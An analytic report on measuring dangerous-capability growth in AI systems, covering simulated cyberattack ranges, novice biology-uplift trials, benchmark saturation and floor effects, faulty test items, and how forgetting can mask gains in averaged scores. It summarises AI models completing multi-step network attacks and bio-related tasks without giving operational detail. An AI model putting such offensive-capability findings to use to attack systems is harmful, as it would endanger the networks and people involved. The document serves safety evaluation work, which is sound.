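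A success of this kind is close to direct proof, because the exploit either works or it doesn't. Failure is harder to interpret. GLM 5.3 did not manage the same attack on Chrome, but Bogaart and colleagues say better prompting or a stronger model could change that. The evaluator may also have stopped too soon. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. GPT-5.3 Codex completed tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours about half the time when given two million tokens per task, and did equally well on 10.5-hour tasks when given ten million.

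A simulated attack range tests whether a system can chain the steps of an attack together. AISI has two, each a small company network with no active defence, and the attacker starts with access to part of it. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. A human expert would need about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which would cost $500 at the price assumed above, or $5,000 for ten attempts. Engineers also have to build the network and reset it for each attempt.

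AISI records the number of steps completed and the number of attempts that reach the end, so its results also show partial progress. A full completion shows that the system can plan and carry out a long attack alone when nobody resists, but not that the same attack would work on a defended network. A failure is again weak evidence, because AISI expects performance to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

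Some similar tests count only complete runs. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists results on CyScenarioBench, a set of end-to-end attacks from the testing company Irregular. Claude Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%. Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none, though they may have made quite different amounts of partial progress. Testers have also had to keep producing harder tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that Irregular released another benchmark in late June, which covers running code on a remote machine, gaining higher privileges and reaching a restricted network.

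Trials with human participants cost the most because they need recruits, laboratory space, supervisors and weeks to run. Researchers give some people access to an AI system, leave others without it, and compare what the two groups achieve. With biological weapons, the worry is often that a model will help someone with little training, and only this kind of trial measures that help directly. A clear difference between the groups is the strongest evidence that a system changes what people can do. If there is no clear difference, the system may not help, or the trial may have been too small to detect the benefit.

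### When test scores and practical help part ways

The best-known trial of this kind found no benefit on its main measure. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either language models or the internet alone. Together, the tasks simulated making a virus from genetic material. Of the participants with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The groups began with almost the same laboratory experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale, so an unlucky assignment probably does not explain the result.

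Each group had about 76 people, so the percentages correspond to only four people with language models and five without. A rough 95% interval for the ratio between the two completion rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the models might have cut the true rate sharply or more than doubled it. The group with language models had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it can't rule out a moderate one. The models of late 2026 are also considerably stronger.

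Computer-based tests gave much more alarming results in the same month. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5% to over 17%. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. Novices with access to a model often approached or surpassed human experts. The exception was a long-form virology test, where the group without models scored slightly higher, at 0.582 against 0.534.

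Evidence from AISI falls between these results. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those with only the internet. AISI checked feasibility in a laboratory. In internal studies, it also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. This is hard to reconcile with the result from Hong and colleagues unless the tasks or the models differed in important ways. The findings appear in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems.

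The results may conflict less than they seem to, because writing a protocol and carrying it out are different steps. A novice with a perfect protocol still has to keep cells alive and handle tiny volumes of liquid. If those steps usually fail, improving the written advice will do little to increase how many people finish. A question set measures the part of the work that language models do best, so its scores can rise steeply while practical help grows slowly. Practical help could also catch up quickly if models became good at coaching people through the physical steps, and the question set's scores would barely reflect the change.

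A continually learning system can change before a trial's results are published. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and published in February 2026. A product that updated itself every week would have changed more than twenty times in between. A trial should therefore use a saved snapshot, and its result applies only to that snapshot. Evaluators can make the result useful for longer by running the cheap tests on the same snapshot, which shows how much practical benefit accompanied a given score. If a later version scores well above the snapshot, an earlier trial that found no benefit no longer offers much reassurance.

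### Cyber ability and general ability in 2026

In 2026, evaluators could compare broad and targeted tests during a period of rapid change. AISI measures cyber ability by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Under AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8 times a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9 times a year.

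In May 2026 AISI reported that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends, but said it was unclear whether this was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. The size of the jump is also uncertain. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI had few human timings for them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. The models are therefore above the old trends, but the suite has too few harder tasks to measure how far above. The earlier trend looks fairly solid, since leaving out any one model keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

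Results on the ranges were similar. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Older models such as GPT-4o stopped making progress early in the attack, however many tokens they used. Mythos Preview and a cyber version of GPT-5.5 kept advancing well past a million tokens, and their best attempts reached the last step. AISI then tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

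| System | The Last Ones: full completions | Cooling Tower: full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |

The two Mythos checkpoints are the closest these results come to a continually learning system, because the model's ability changed while its name stayed the same. AISI noted that a notable jump in capability doesn't always require a new release. With ten attempts each, chance could account for much of the difference in either column. But Epoch AI found in other tests that the early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, and that the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

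Using an early version of its cyber index, which combined about fifteen benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a known flaw. Very few measure how well it finds new ones, and the models were already scoring close to the maximum on those. Other evidence on discovery was mixed. The number of serious vulnerabilities reported at 21 organisations in May was 262% above its 2025 level, but companies were also spending much more on looking for them. In curl, a heavily checked software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

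The general index rose at about its earlier rate in spring 2026 and showed no sign of a leap in attack skills. OpenAI's o1 scored about 141 in December 2024, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Extending a straight line through those two points gives about 160 for late April 2026 and 162 for early June. Epoch AI's data put the records at those dates at 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 162.5 for Claude Fable 5. The first value has an uncertainty interval of 159 to 165, so neither record stands out from that trend.

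The general and cyber results don't cover quite the same models, which weakens the comparison. The early version of Mythos Preview has a cyber index value but no general one, and the general record from April belongs to GPT-5.5 Pro, whereas AISI tested GPT-5.5. General ability may also have risen faster than the public index showed. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card, reports that the slope of the company's internal version of the index increased with Mythos Preview, to between 1.86 and 4.28 times its earlier value, depending on the method. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that a private index with more of the right benchmarks might have detected a change that the public one missed.

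By November the general index had also risen above its earlier trend. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, compared with the previous record of 169, set by Astra. Bogaart and colleagues say this is higher than the trend before Astra would have predicted, but caution that it is one data point. The time between the April jump and this one shouldn't be read as a warning time, because different models produced the two jumps. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM 5.3 matched the cyber ability the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Anyone can download and retrain a model like that, so evaluators should expect some continually learning systems to start with a high level of attack skill.

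A rise in the general index may not mean that every dangerous ability has grown. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI progress around 2024, but warned that it might not extend to tasks where correctness is hard to verify. The measures mainly covered programming and mathematics. An AI's ability to manipulate people or coach a novice in laboratory work could improve at a different rate, so an evaluator concerned about those abilities has to test them directly.

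Each kind of test misses some growth that another kind can detect.

| Kind of test | Growth it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Broad index | Gains across many domains at once, including domains nobody listed | A gain in one narrow domain, especially one with few benchmarks in the index |
| Domain index, such as Epoch AI's cyber index | A sudden jump in one domain relative to the others | Long-term trends, and skills that its benchmarks barely cover, such as finding new flaws |
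| Expert question set | New knowledge that people would otherwise need a specialist to supply | Skill with tools, and whether anyone can act on the answers |
| Agentic tasks | Gains in single steps of an attack | Whether the system can combine the steps over many hours |
| Simulated attack range | Gains in planning and persistence across a whole attack | Performance against active defenders, and small gains when attempts are few |
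| Trial with human participants | Growth in the practical help a system gives people | Moderate effects in a small trial, and anything the system learns after the snapshot |

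## Checking that each benchmark can still register a gain

Even a benchmark of the right kind can show little improvement if the reference checkpoint already passes nearly every item. The same is true if the checkpoint fails nearly every item, because a system can improve a good deal before its first success on an item. An evaluator should check for both problems before relying on a benchmark, and again as the system learns.

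### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score that seems attainable. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated. LiveBench, a set of regularly refreshed questions, had stagnated when the researchers collected their data. Its top five models scored within about one point of each other, but only around 79%. A new kind of model could still pull ahead on a stagnated benchmark, whereas a saturated one needs new items.

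To put a number on this, the researchers calculate a saturation index from the number of test items, *n*, and the scores of the first and fifth best models, s₁ and s₅:

1. Effective sample size: n_eff = n^0.5
2. Standard error of the difference: SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n_eff )
3. Normalised spread: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
4. Saturation index: S = exp(−R²)

The standard error estimates how far apart two equally good models might score by chance, so R compares the actual spread in scores with the expected noise. The index is close to 1 when the top scores lie well within the noise and close to 0 when they lie far apart. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high. They shrink the sample size in the first step because benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise dominate the comparison.

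For example, a benchmark might have 400 items, with the best model scoring 92% and the fifth best 90%. The effective sample size is 20, so the standard error is √((0.0736 + 0.09) / 20) = 0.090. R is then 0.02 / 0.090 = 0.22, and the index is exp(−0.049) = 0.95, or very high saturation. Using all 400 items instead lowers the standard error to 0.020, which raises R to 0.99 and lowers the index to 0.38, or moderate saturation.

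The test and the models are the same in both calculations, so the label depends heavily on a convention about sample size. The two-point gap isn't significant in either calculation, since a conventional 95% test requires R to be at least 1.96. When Akhtar and colleagues repeated their analysis with full sample sizes, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same category. An evaluator can use the index to rank candidate benchmarks for a suite but shouldn't reject one for crossing 0.7. Other work already uses these categories, including *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026).

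The index also measures only the first of the two conditions. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it doesn't measure how much room remains above that score. LiveBench, at 79%, has a higher index (0.99) than MATH-500 (0.92), where the top five scores were between 98.2% and 99.2%.

### Which benchmarks fill up

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29, including 14 with very high saturation. The share with high or very high saturation was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five years. That trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age and test size had the most consistent effects when the researchers considered all the factors together.

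The effect of size is partly built into the formula, because adding items shrinks the standard error and lowers the index even if the gap between two models stays the same. The practical advice still holds, because a larger test can detect smaller differences, but size doesn't guarantee that. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that a benchmark with many observations may be poor at ranking models if the results vary more with the tasks and the surrounding software than with the model.

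Two common safeguards showed no clear benefit. Benchmarks with private test questions were about as saturated as public ones, and benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests. The result for open-ended answers comes from comparing groups of 31 and 28 benchmarks of similar age. The result for private questions is much weaker because the sample had only four private benchmarks. If two of those four were saturated, the true share among private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Akhtar and colleagues reject the idea that public benchmarks saturate faster, but four private benchmarks are too few to settle it. Private questions also help keep a system from learning the answers.

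The study also relied on public leaderboards, which may be out of date or contain only the results that developers chose to report. It was observational, so it can't show that age causes saturation. Expert-written benchmarks held up better than others of similar age, so expert authorship is reasonable to look for, though it hasn't been proven to protect against saturation.

### Adapting the idea to one system

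The saturation index compares models from different developers, and their scores can bunch together on a test that still leaves room for one system to improve. In the example with 400 items, the best models were within two points of each other but at least eight points below a perfect score. For a learning system, the evaluator should compare the room above the reference checkpoint with the smallest gain that would stand out from noise. If the checkpoint scores s₀ and the highest attainable score is *c*, then

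headroom = c − s₀

smallest clear gain ≈ 1.96 × √( [s₀(1 − s₀) + c(1 − c)] / n )

Suppose the checkpoint scores 92% on 400 sound items. The headroom is 8 points, and a rise to 100% would be clear because it exceeds the required gain of about 2.7 points. Now suppose that 20 of the items have wrong answer keys, so that a perfect system would score 95%. The headroom shrinks to 3 points, but the smallest clear gain is 3.4, so even a system that had learned everything the test covers would not show a clear gain. Comparing the two copies item by item lowers the required gain somewhat but doesn't add headroom.

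A more direct check is to run the benchmark on a system known to be better at the skill, such as a newer model from the same family, or on the reference checkpoint with an expert's hints. If the score is no higher than the reference checkpoint's unaided score, the benchmark is unlikely to reveal a similar improvement from learning. The evaluator should repeat the check with the latest snapshot as the baseline, because a suite that can show growth since release may still miss further growth.

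### When nearly every attempt fails

A test can also be so hard that models of different ability all score near zero, which is called a floor effect. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) gave five AI models 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved by August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero. Those four may differ considerably in mathematical ability, but the benchmark can't show it.

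A score of zero also says less than it appears to. A system with a success rate of *p* fails all of *n* independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with *n* failures at 95% confidence:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After ten failures in ten attempts, p_max is about 26%, so the system might still succeed in a quarter of real attacks. The limit falls to 9.5% after thirty failures in a row and to 3% after a hundred. Growth is just as hard to detect with ten attempts, because a system whose success rate rose tenfold, from 1% to 10%, would still fail all ten about 35% of the time.

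Running more attempts is the simplest remedy, but it soon becomes expensive on a long simulated attack. Adding easier tasks of the same kind is often cheaper. Under the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the evidence that one attempt gives about a small change in ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the system's chance of completing the task. This is 0.25 for a task the system completes half the time and about 0.02 for one it completes 2% of the time, so the evaluator would need about 13 attempts at the harder task to learn as much as from one at the easier task. A task the system completes 98% of the time would also need about 13 attempts, so floors and ceilings weaken a test equally. Tasks that the reference checkpoint completes between 20% and 80% of the time give at least 64% of the maximum evidence. A suite should start with tasks in that range and add harder ones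 to measure later gains.

Partial credit provides more information from each attempt. The evaluator divides a task into steps and records how many the system completes, as AISI does on its 32-step range. The table illustrates this with a six-step attack that ends at the first failed step.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing the whole attack | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
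| 30% | 0.07% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.98 |
| 70% | 12% | 2.06 |

In ten attempts at either of the two lower levels, the evaluator would probably see no complete attack, but the average number of steps more than doubles between them. Detecting that improvement by counting only complete attacks would take about nine times as many attempts as counting steps. Between 50% and 70%, it would take only about twice as many, so partial credit helps most near the floor.

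Partial credit can also mislead. An agent may complete more early steps without getting any better at the step that blocks the attack, and a scoring scheme built around one route gives no credit to an agent that finds another. Evaluators should therefore report the average, the furthest step reached and the step that stopped the attempt.

Some tasks naturally produce a continuous score. METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already cut from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved on their starting record by about 1% and 1.5%. A pass mark of 5%, for example, would have given both the same failing result as the models that made no progress. But fine measurement also makes it easier to mistake noise for growth. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to improve the record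 too, but METR found that their apparent gains were only random variation.

### Whether sudden jumps come from the metric

Graded scores give early warning only if ability grows gradually underneath, and researchers have argued about that for years. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, which are absent in small language models and appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple version of the argument. Let a hidden score grow smoothly with the scale of the model, *s*:

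z = a × log(s) + b

If the benchmark counts a pass only when *z* exceeds some fixed value, the result jumps from 0 to 1 at that value, even though the model itself has not changed abruptly. A score for the whole six-step attack behaves similarly, staying near zero while every step improves. Schaeffer and colleagues replotted many reported jumps with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves.

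Other researchers have found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at intermediate points in training on two multiple-choice exams, scoring them by accuracy, by the probability they gave to the correct answer, and by a measure of prediction error. All three measures began to improve only after the models' training loss (their average error at predicting text) had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once.

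*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) takes a position between these two. It compares models that differ only in their random starting values and finds that some improve steadily while others jump. The probability that a model has learned the skill, however, changes smoothly with scale. The experiments used toy models and partly reset language models, so the result may not carry over to the largest systems. If it does, an evaluator following one continually learning system could see a sudden jump even if average progress across many such systems is steady. A review from October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

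An evaluator can act before this question is settled. Recording partial scores takes little effort and gives early warning if growth is gradual. Growth may also be sudden, so flat partial scores don't justify testing rarely. The evaluator should also keep the score for complete success, even if a jump in that score comes entirely from the metric, because the hospital's computers stop working only when the whole attack succeeds.

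### Faulty items and false ceilings

Scores can also level off because some items are impossible to pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark that many developers had used to track progress in programming. Each of its 500 tasks asks a model to fix a real problem in an open-source project, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting it.

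At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Most often, the hidden tests required a particular implementation and rejected other correct ones. In one task, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which was not in the instructions. Other tests checked for features that the instructions did not include. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

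About 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty. If all of them were impossible, the highest attainable score would be about 83.6%, less than three points above the best result at the time. Models could score higher than that, however, by passing some faulty tasks whose answers they had seen in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A gain near that ceiling might therefore reflect memory rather than skill. The audit also concentrated on tasks that a model often failed, so it provides little evidence about tests that accept wrong solutions.

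OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review, backed by a human check, found 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, while a panel of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

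If all of those tasks were impossible, no model could score much above 70%, yet the best one scored 80.3%, so models must be passing some of the broken tasks. One explanation is weak tests. The engineers' most common complaint was that an incomplete fix could pass, which they judged to be true of 9.4% of the benchmark. Faults in a suite can therefore hide a gain or create a false one, so evaluators should audit a sample of passes as well as failures.

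Correcting the items helps, but scores from before and after the correction are no longer directly comparable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported that the model scored a record 31% (15 of 48 problems) on Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark, which addressed errors in 42% of all problems and kept 43 problems in Tier 4. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the new Tier 4 and GPT-5.5 about 75%.

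The difference between 31% and 88% combines better models with better items. Anyone following a learning system would need to run the saved reference checkpoint on the corrected problems. The corrected version soon filled up as well. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

### How METR ran out of long tasks

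METR, like AISI, measures ability by time horizon. This measure has no maximum score, but it too needs hard enough tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators fit a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. To locate that point, evaluators need to include tasks that the model usually fails.

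In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that would take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The next models soon approached the limit of what the suite could measure. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model's successes on some of the hardest tasks made it difficult to set an upper limit. He concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in AI progress was real.

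METR could estimate only that the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder reported that just five of the 228 tasks were that long. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The task lengths also contain errors. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting them might lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

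Repeating the same five long tasks would have done little to make up for having so few. METR already runs each task six times, and the results often depend more on the task than on chance. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR has since raised the ceiling on what it can measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present new results from November and warn that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. That leaves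 plenty of room for improvement, but people have to score the results, and a test that every design fails can't show whether the failed designs are getting better. To show gradual growth, such a task needs a graded scale, perhaps with credit for a sound idea in a flawed design.

### What a full benchmark is still good for

A saturated benchmark can still detect losses. If the reference checkpoint scores 99% on 500 questions, a better system can gain at most one point, but a fall to 95% would be almost four times the standard error. Since many of these benchmarks are cheap to run, an evaluator can use them after every update to check for forgetting. A sudden fall may also reveal a fault in the test, such as a broken tool or a safeguard that has started blocking harmless questions.

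Evaluators can sometimes also recover information about gains from saturated items. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses a judge model to compare answers in pairs, even on items that most systems solve. On items that at least three reference models had solved, this method predicted other models' ability with 19% of the baseline's squared error. The benefit was smaller on more saturated items, where the error was 65% of the baseline if at least eight reference models had solved them and 49% if all had. Pairwise judging may therefore keep a benchmark useful for longer, but it works best before the benchmark is fully saturated.

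Once the reference checkpoint scores near the maximum on a test of a dangerous ability, the test no longer serves its main purpose, which is to rule the danger out. A model that tries hard and fails at tasks easier than a real attack probably can't carry out the attack, but developers can't make that argument about a model that passes. Every later version will pass too, whether or not it has become more dangerous. A near-perfect score also doesn't prove that a system can cause serious harm, since real attacks involve obstacles that the test leaves out. If a dangerous system would pass 99% of the time and a harmless one 98% of the time, a pass barely helps to tell them apart. The developer then has to find a harder test that the system still fails, or apply the safeguards as if the system had crossed the threshold.

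## Reporting scores so that forgetting does not hide a gain

Even when every benchmark in a suite has room to register a gain, the evaluator can lose the gain by averaging it with other results. Suppose a suite covers 20 domains with equal weight. After an update, the system scores 30 points higher at writing exploits and 1.5 points lower in each of the other 19 domains. The average changes by

(30 − 19 × 1.5) / 20 = (30 − 28.5) / 20 = 0.075 points

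Nobody would investigate a change of less than a tenth of a point. This is masking, in which losses in other domains cancel a gain in one domain when the scores are averaged, and many small losses are enough to do it. Even without any forgetting, the average would have risen by only 1.5 points.

### How the weights change the answer

If the domain with the gain has weight *w* and the others share the rest, the average changes by

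30w − 1.5(1 − w) = 31.5w − 1.5

The sign of the result depends on the weight.

| Weighting | Weight of exploit writing | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|
| By number of items, with 100 exploit items out of 10,000 | 1% | −1.2 points |
| Equal weight for every domain | 5% | +0.1 points |
| Double weight for exploit writing | 10% | +1.7 points |
| Equal weight for four groups, with exploit writing one of two domains in its group | 12.5% | +2.4 points |
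| Half the total for exploit writing | 50% | +14.3 points |

Weighting by number of items is easy to do by accident, because pooling all the answers and counting the correct ones has that effect. It is a poor choice here because dangerous-capability tests are expensive to write, so they tend to be short and would count least. Weighting exploit writing heavily solves the problem only for exploit writing. If it gets half the total weight, each of the other 19 domains gets 2.6%, and a 30-point gain in virology would add just 0.8 points to the overall score.

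Averages can still reveal small gains spread across many domains. With 300 items per domain and scores near 50%, a single domain has to rise by about 8 points to stand out from chance. If all 20 domains rose by 3 points, none would stand out, but the average over all 6,000 items would, because there a rise of about 1.8 points is enough. An evaluator should therefore keep the average but never rely on it alone.

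### The classical measures of transfer

Researchers in continual learning have long measured more than the average score. In 2017, David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato proposed three measures for a system that learns *T* tasks in order and is tested on all of them after each one. Let R(i, j) be the system's score on task *j* after it learns task *i*, and let b(j) be its score on task *j* before it learns any of them.

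- Average accuracy = (1/T) × Σ R(T, j), over all tasks
- Backward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], over all tasks but the last
- Forward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ [R(j − 1, j) − b(j)], over all tasks but the first

Backward transfer measures how later learning changed the score on earlier tasks, and a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer measures how much earlier learning helped with a task before the system trained on it.

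A hypothetical agent learns programming, then network administration, then report writing. The evaluator also tests it on exploit writing, which nobody trains it to do.

| Stage | Programming | Network administration | Report writing | Exploit writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference checkpoint | 40 | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| After programming | 80 | 35 | 50 | 20 |
| After network administration | 72 | 75 | 48 | 40 |
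| After report writing | 66 | 69 | 80 | 38 |

For the three trained tasks, the measures are

- average accuracy = (66 + 69 + 80) / 3 = 71.7
- backward transfer = [(66 − 80) + (69 − 75)] / 2 = −10
- forward transfer = [(35 − 30) + (48 − 50)] / 2 = 1.5

The agent's exploit-writing score has almost quadrupled, but none of these three measures includes that column. Someone who saw only the three numbers would conclude that the agent had forgotten some of its earlier training and that its tasks barely helped one another. If exploit writing were the next task on the training list, forward transfer would include its 28-point gain, but the average with the other two values would be only 10.3.

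The negative backward transfer is also easy to misread, because the agent's programming score has fallen 14 points from its peak but is still 26 points above the reference checkpoint. Backward transfer uses the peak as its baseline because it is meant to measure how much performance is lost during later training. To see what the agent has gained, the evaluator should compare every entry with the first row and include columns for dangerous tasks that the agent was not trained on.

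### Counting items instead of comparing scores

Gains and losses can also cancel within a single benchmark. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) sorts test items into four outcomes, depending on whether the model passed each item before and after training. On an invented test with 400 items, the outcomes might be as follows.

| | Passes after | Fails after |
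|---|---|---|
| **Passed before** | Retention: 140 | Forgetting: 60 |
| **Failed before** | Backward transfer: 64 | Non-acquisition: 136 |

The score rises from 200 items to 204, or one percentage point, because the system forgot 60 items (15%) and newly solved 64 (16%). Backward transfer here counts only gains, unlike the 2017 measure, which subtracts losses from gains. The evaluator can read the 64 newly solved items. If most of them involve the same kind of software flaw, the system has probably learned something specific, which the evaluator could not tell from the score alone.

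Multiple-choice tests complicate the count because a model can guess correctly before training and wrongly afterwards without having forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among *k* options. There is then one lucky guess for every k − 1 wrong ones, so a model with accuracy *a* has a share of lucky answers

x = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

They estimate the forgetting due to chance as the share of lucky answers before training times the error rate afterwards. They subtract that from the raw count and set any negative result to zero:

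forgetting = max( F − x_before × (1 − a_after), 0 )

backward transfer = max( BT − (1 − a_before) × x_after, 0 )

F and BT are the raw shares of items lost and gained. In the paper's example, a model falls from 80% to 70% on a test with four options, so raw forgetting is 10 points. Dividing the initial error rate of 0.20 by the three wrong options gives the share of lucky answers before training, 0.067. Multiplying that by the later error rate of 0.30 gives 0.02, so corrected forgetting is 10 − 2 = 8 points. The paper gives about 6 points in both the 2025 first version and the version published at ICLR 2026, so anyone applying the method should work from the formula.

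The formula also has a weakness that matters more when the goal is to find gains. It multiplies the lucky answers by the error rate over all items, including those the model can answer without guessing. But a model that guessed at an item and has learned nothing since will guess again, and with four options it will be wrong three times out of four. Take a model that scores 80% and doesn't change. It guesses on 26.7% of the items and gets a quarter of those right. If it guesses again in a second run, it will lose 5% of all items and gain another 5% by luck. The formula subtracts only 1.3 points from each, which leaves 3.7 points of apparent forgetting and 3.7 points of apparent new ability.

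Real models often repeat their guesses, so the error is usually smaller. Intellect-2, one model in the study, seems to have changed very little in training, and its corrected figures were 1.3% for forgetting and 1.4% for backward transfer. Harmon and colleagues also tried a stricter count, using only items where two runs agree, and found the same overall trends. An evaluator with a saved reference checkpoint can measure the error directly by running the checkpoint twice and counting the items whose results change.

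### Which kinds of training produce hidden gains

Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 pairs of models, each before and after a stage of training, on about 100 sub-benchmarks with at least three runs each. The table gives one or two examples for each kind of training. A base model has learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning teaches it to answer requests, and reasoning training teaches it to work through a problem before answering.

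| Training | Example | Forgetting overall | Backward transfer overall | Largest backward transfer in one category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, mostly on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% | 13.8% (common sense) |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 8.2% | 11.0% | 19.0% (multiple-choice maths) |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ-32B | 5.4% | 10.3% | 54.8% (free-form maths) |
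| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 32B | 3.9% | 6.2% | 32.2% (free-form maths) |
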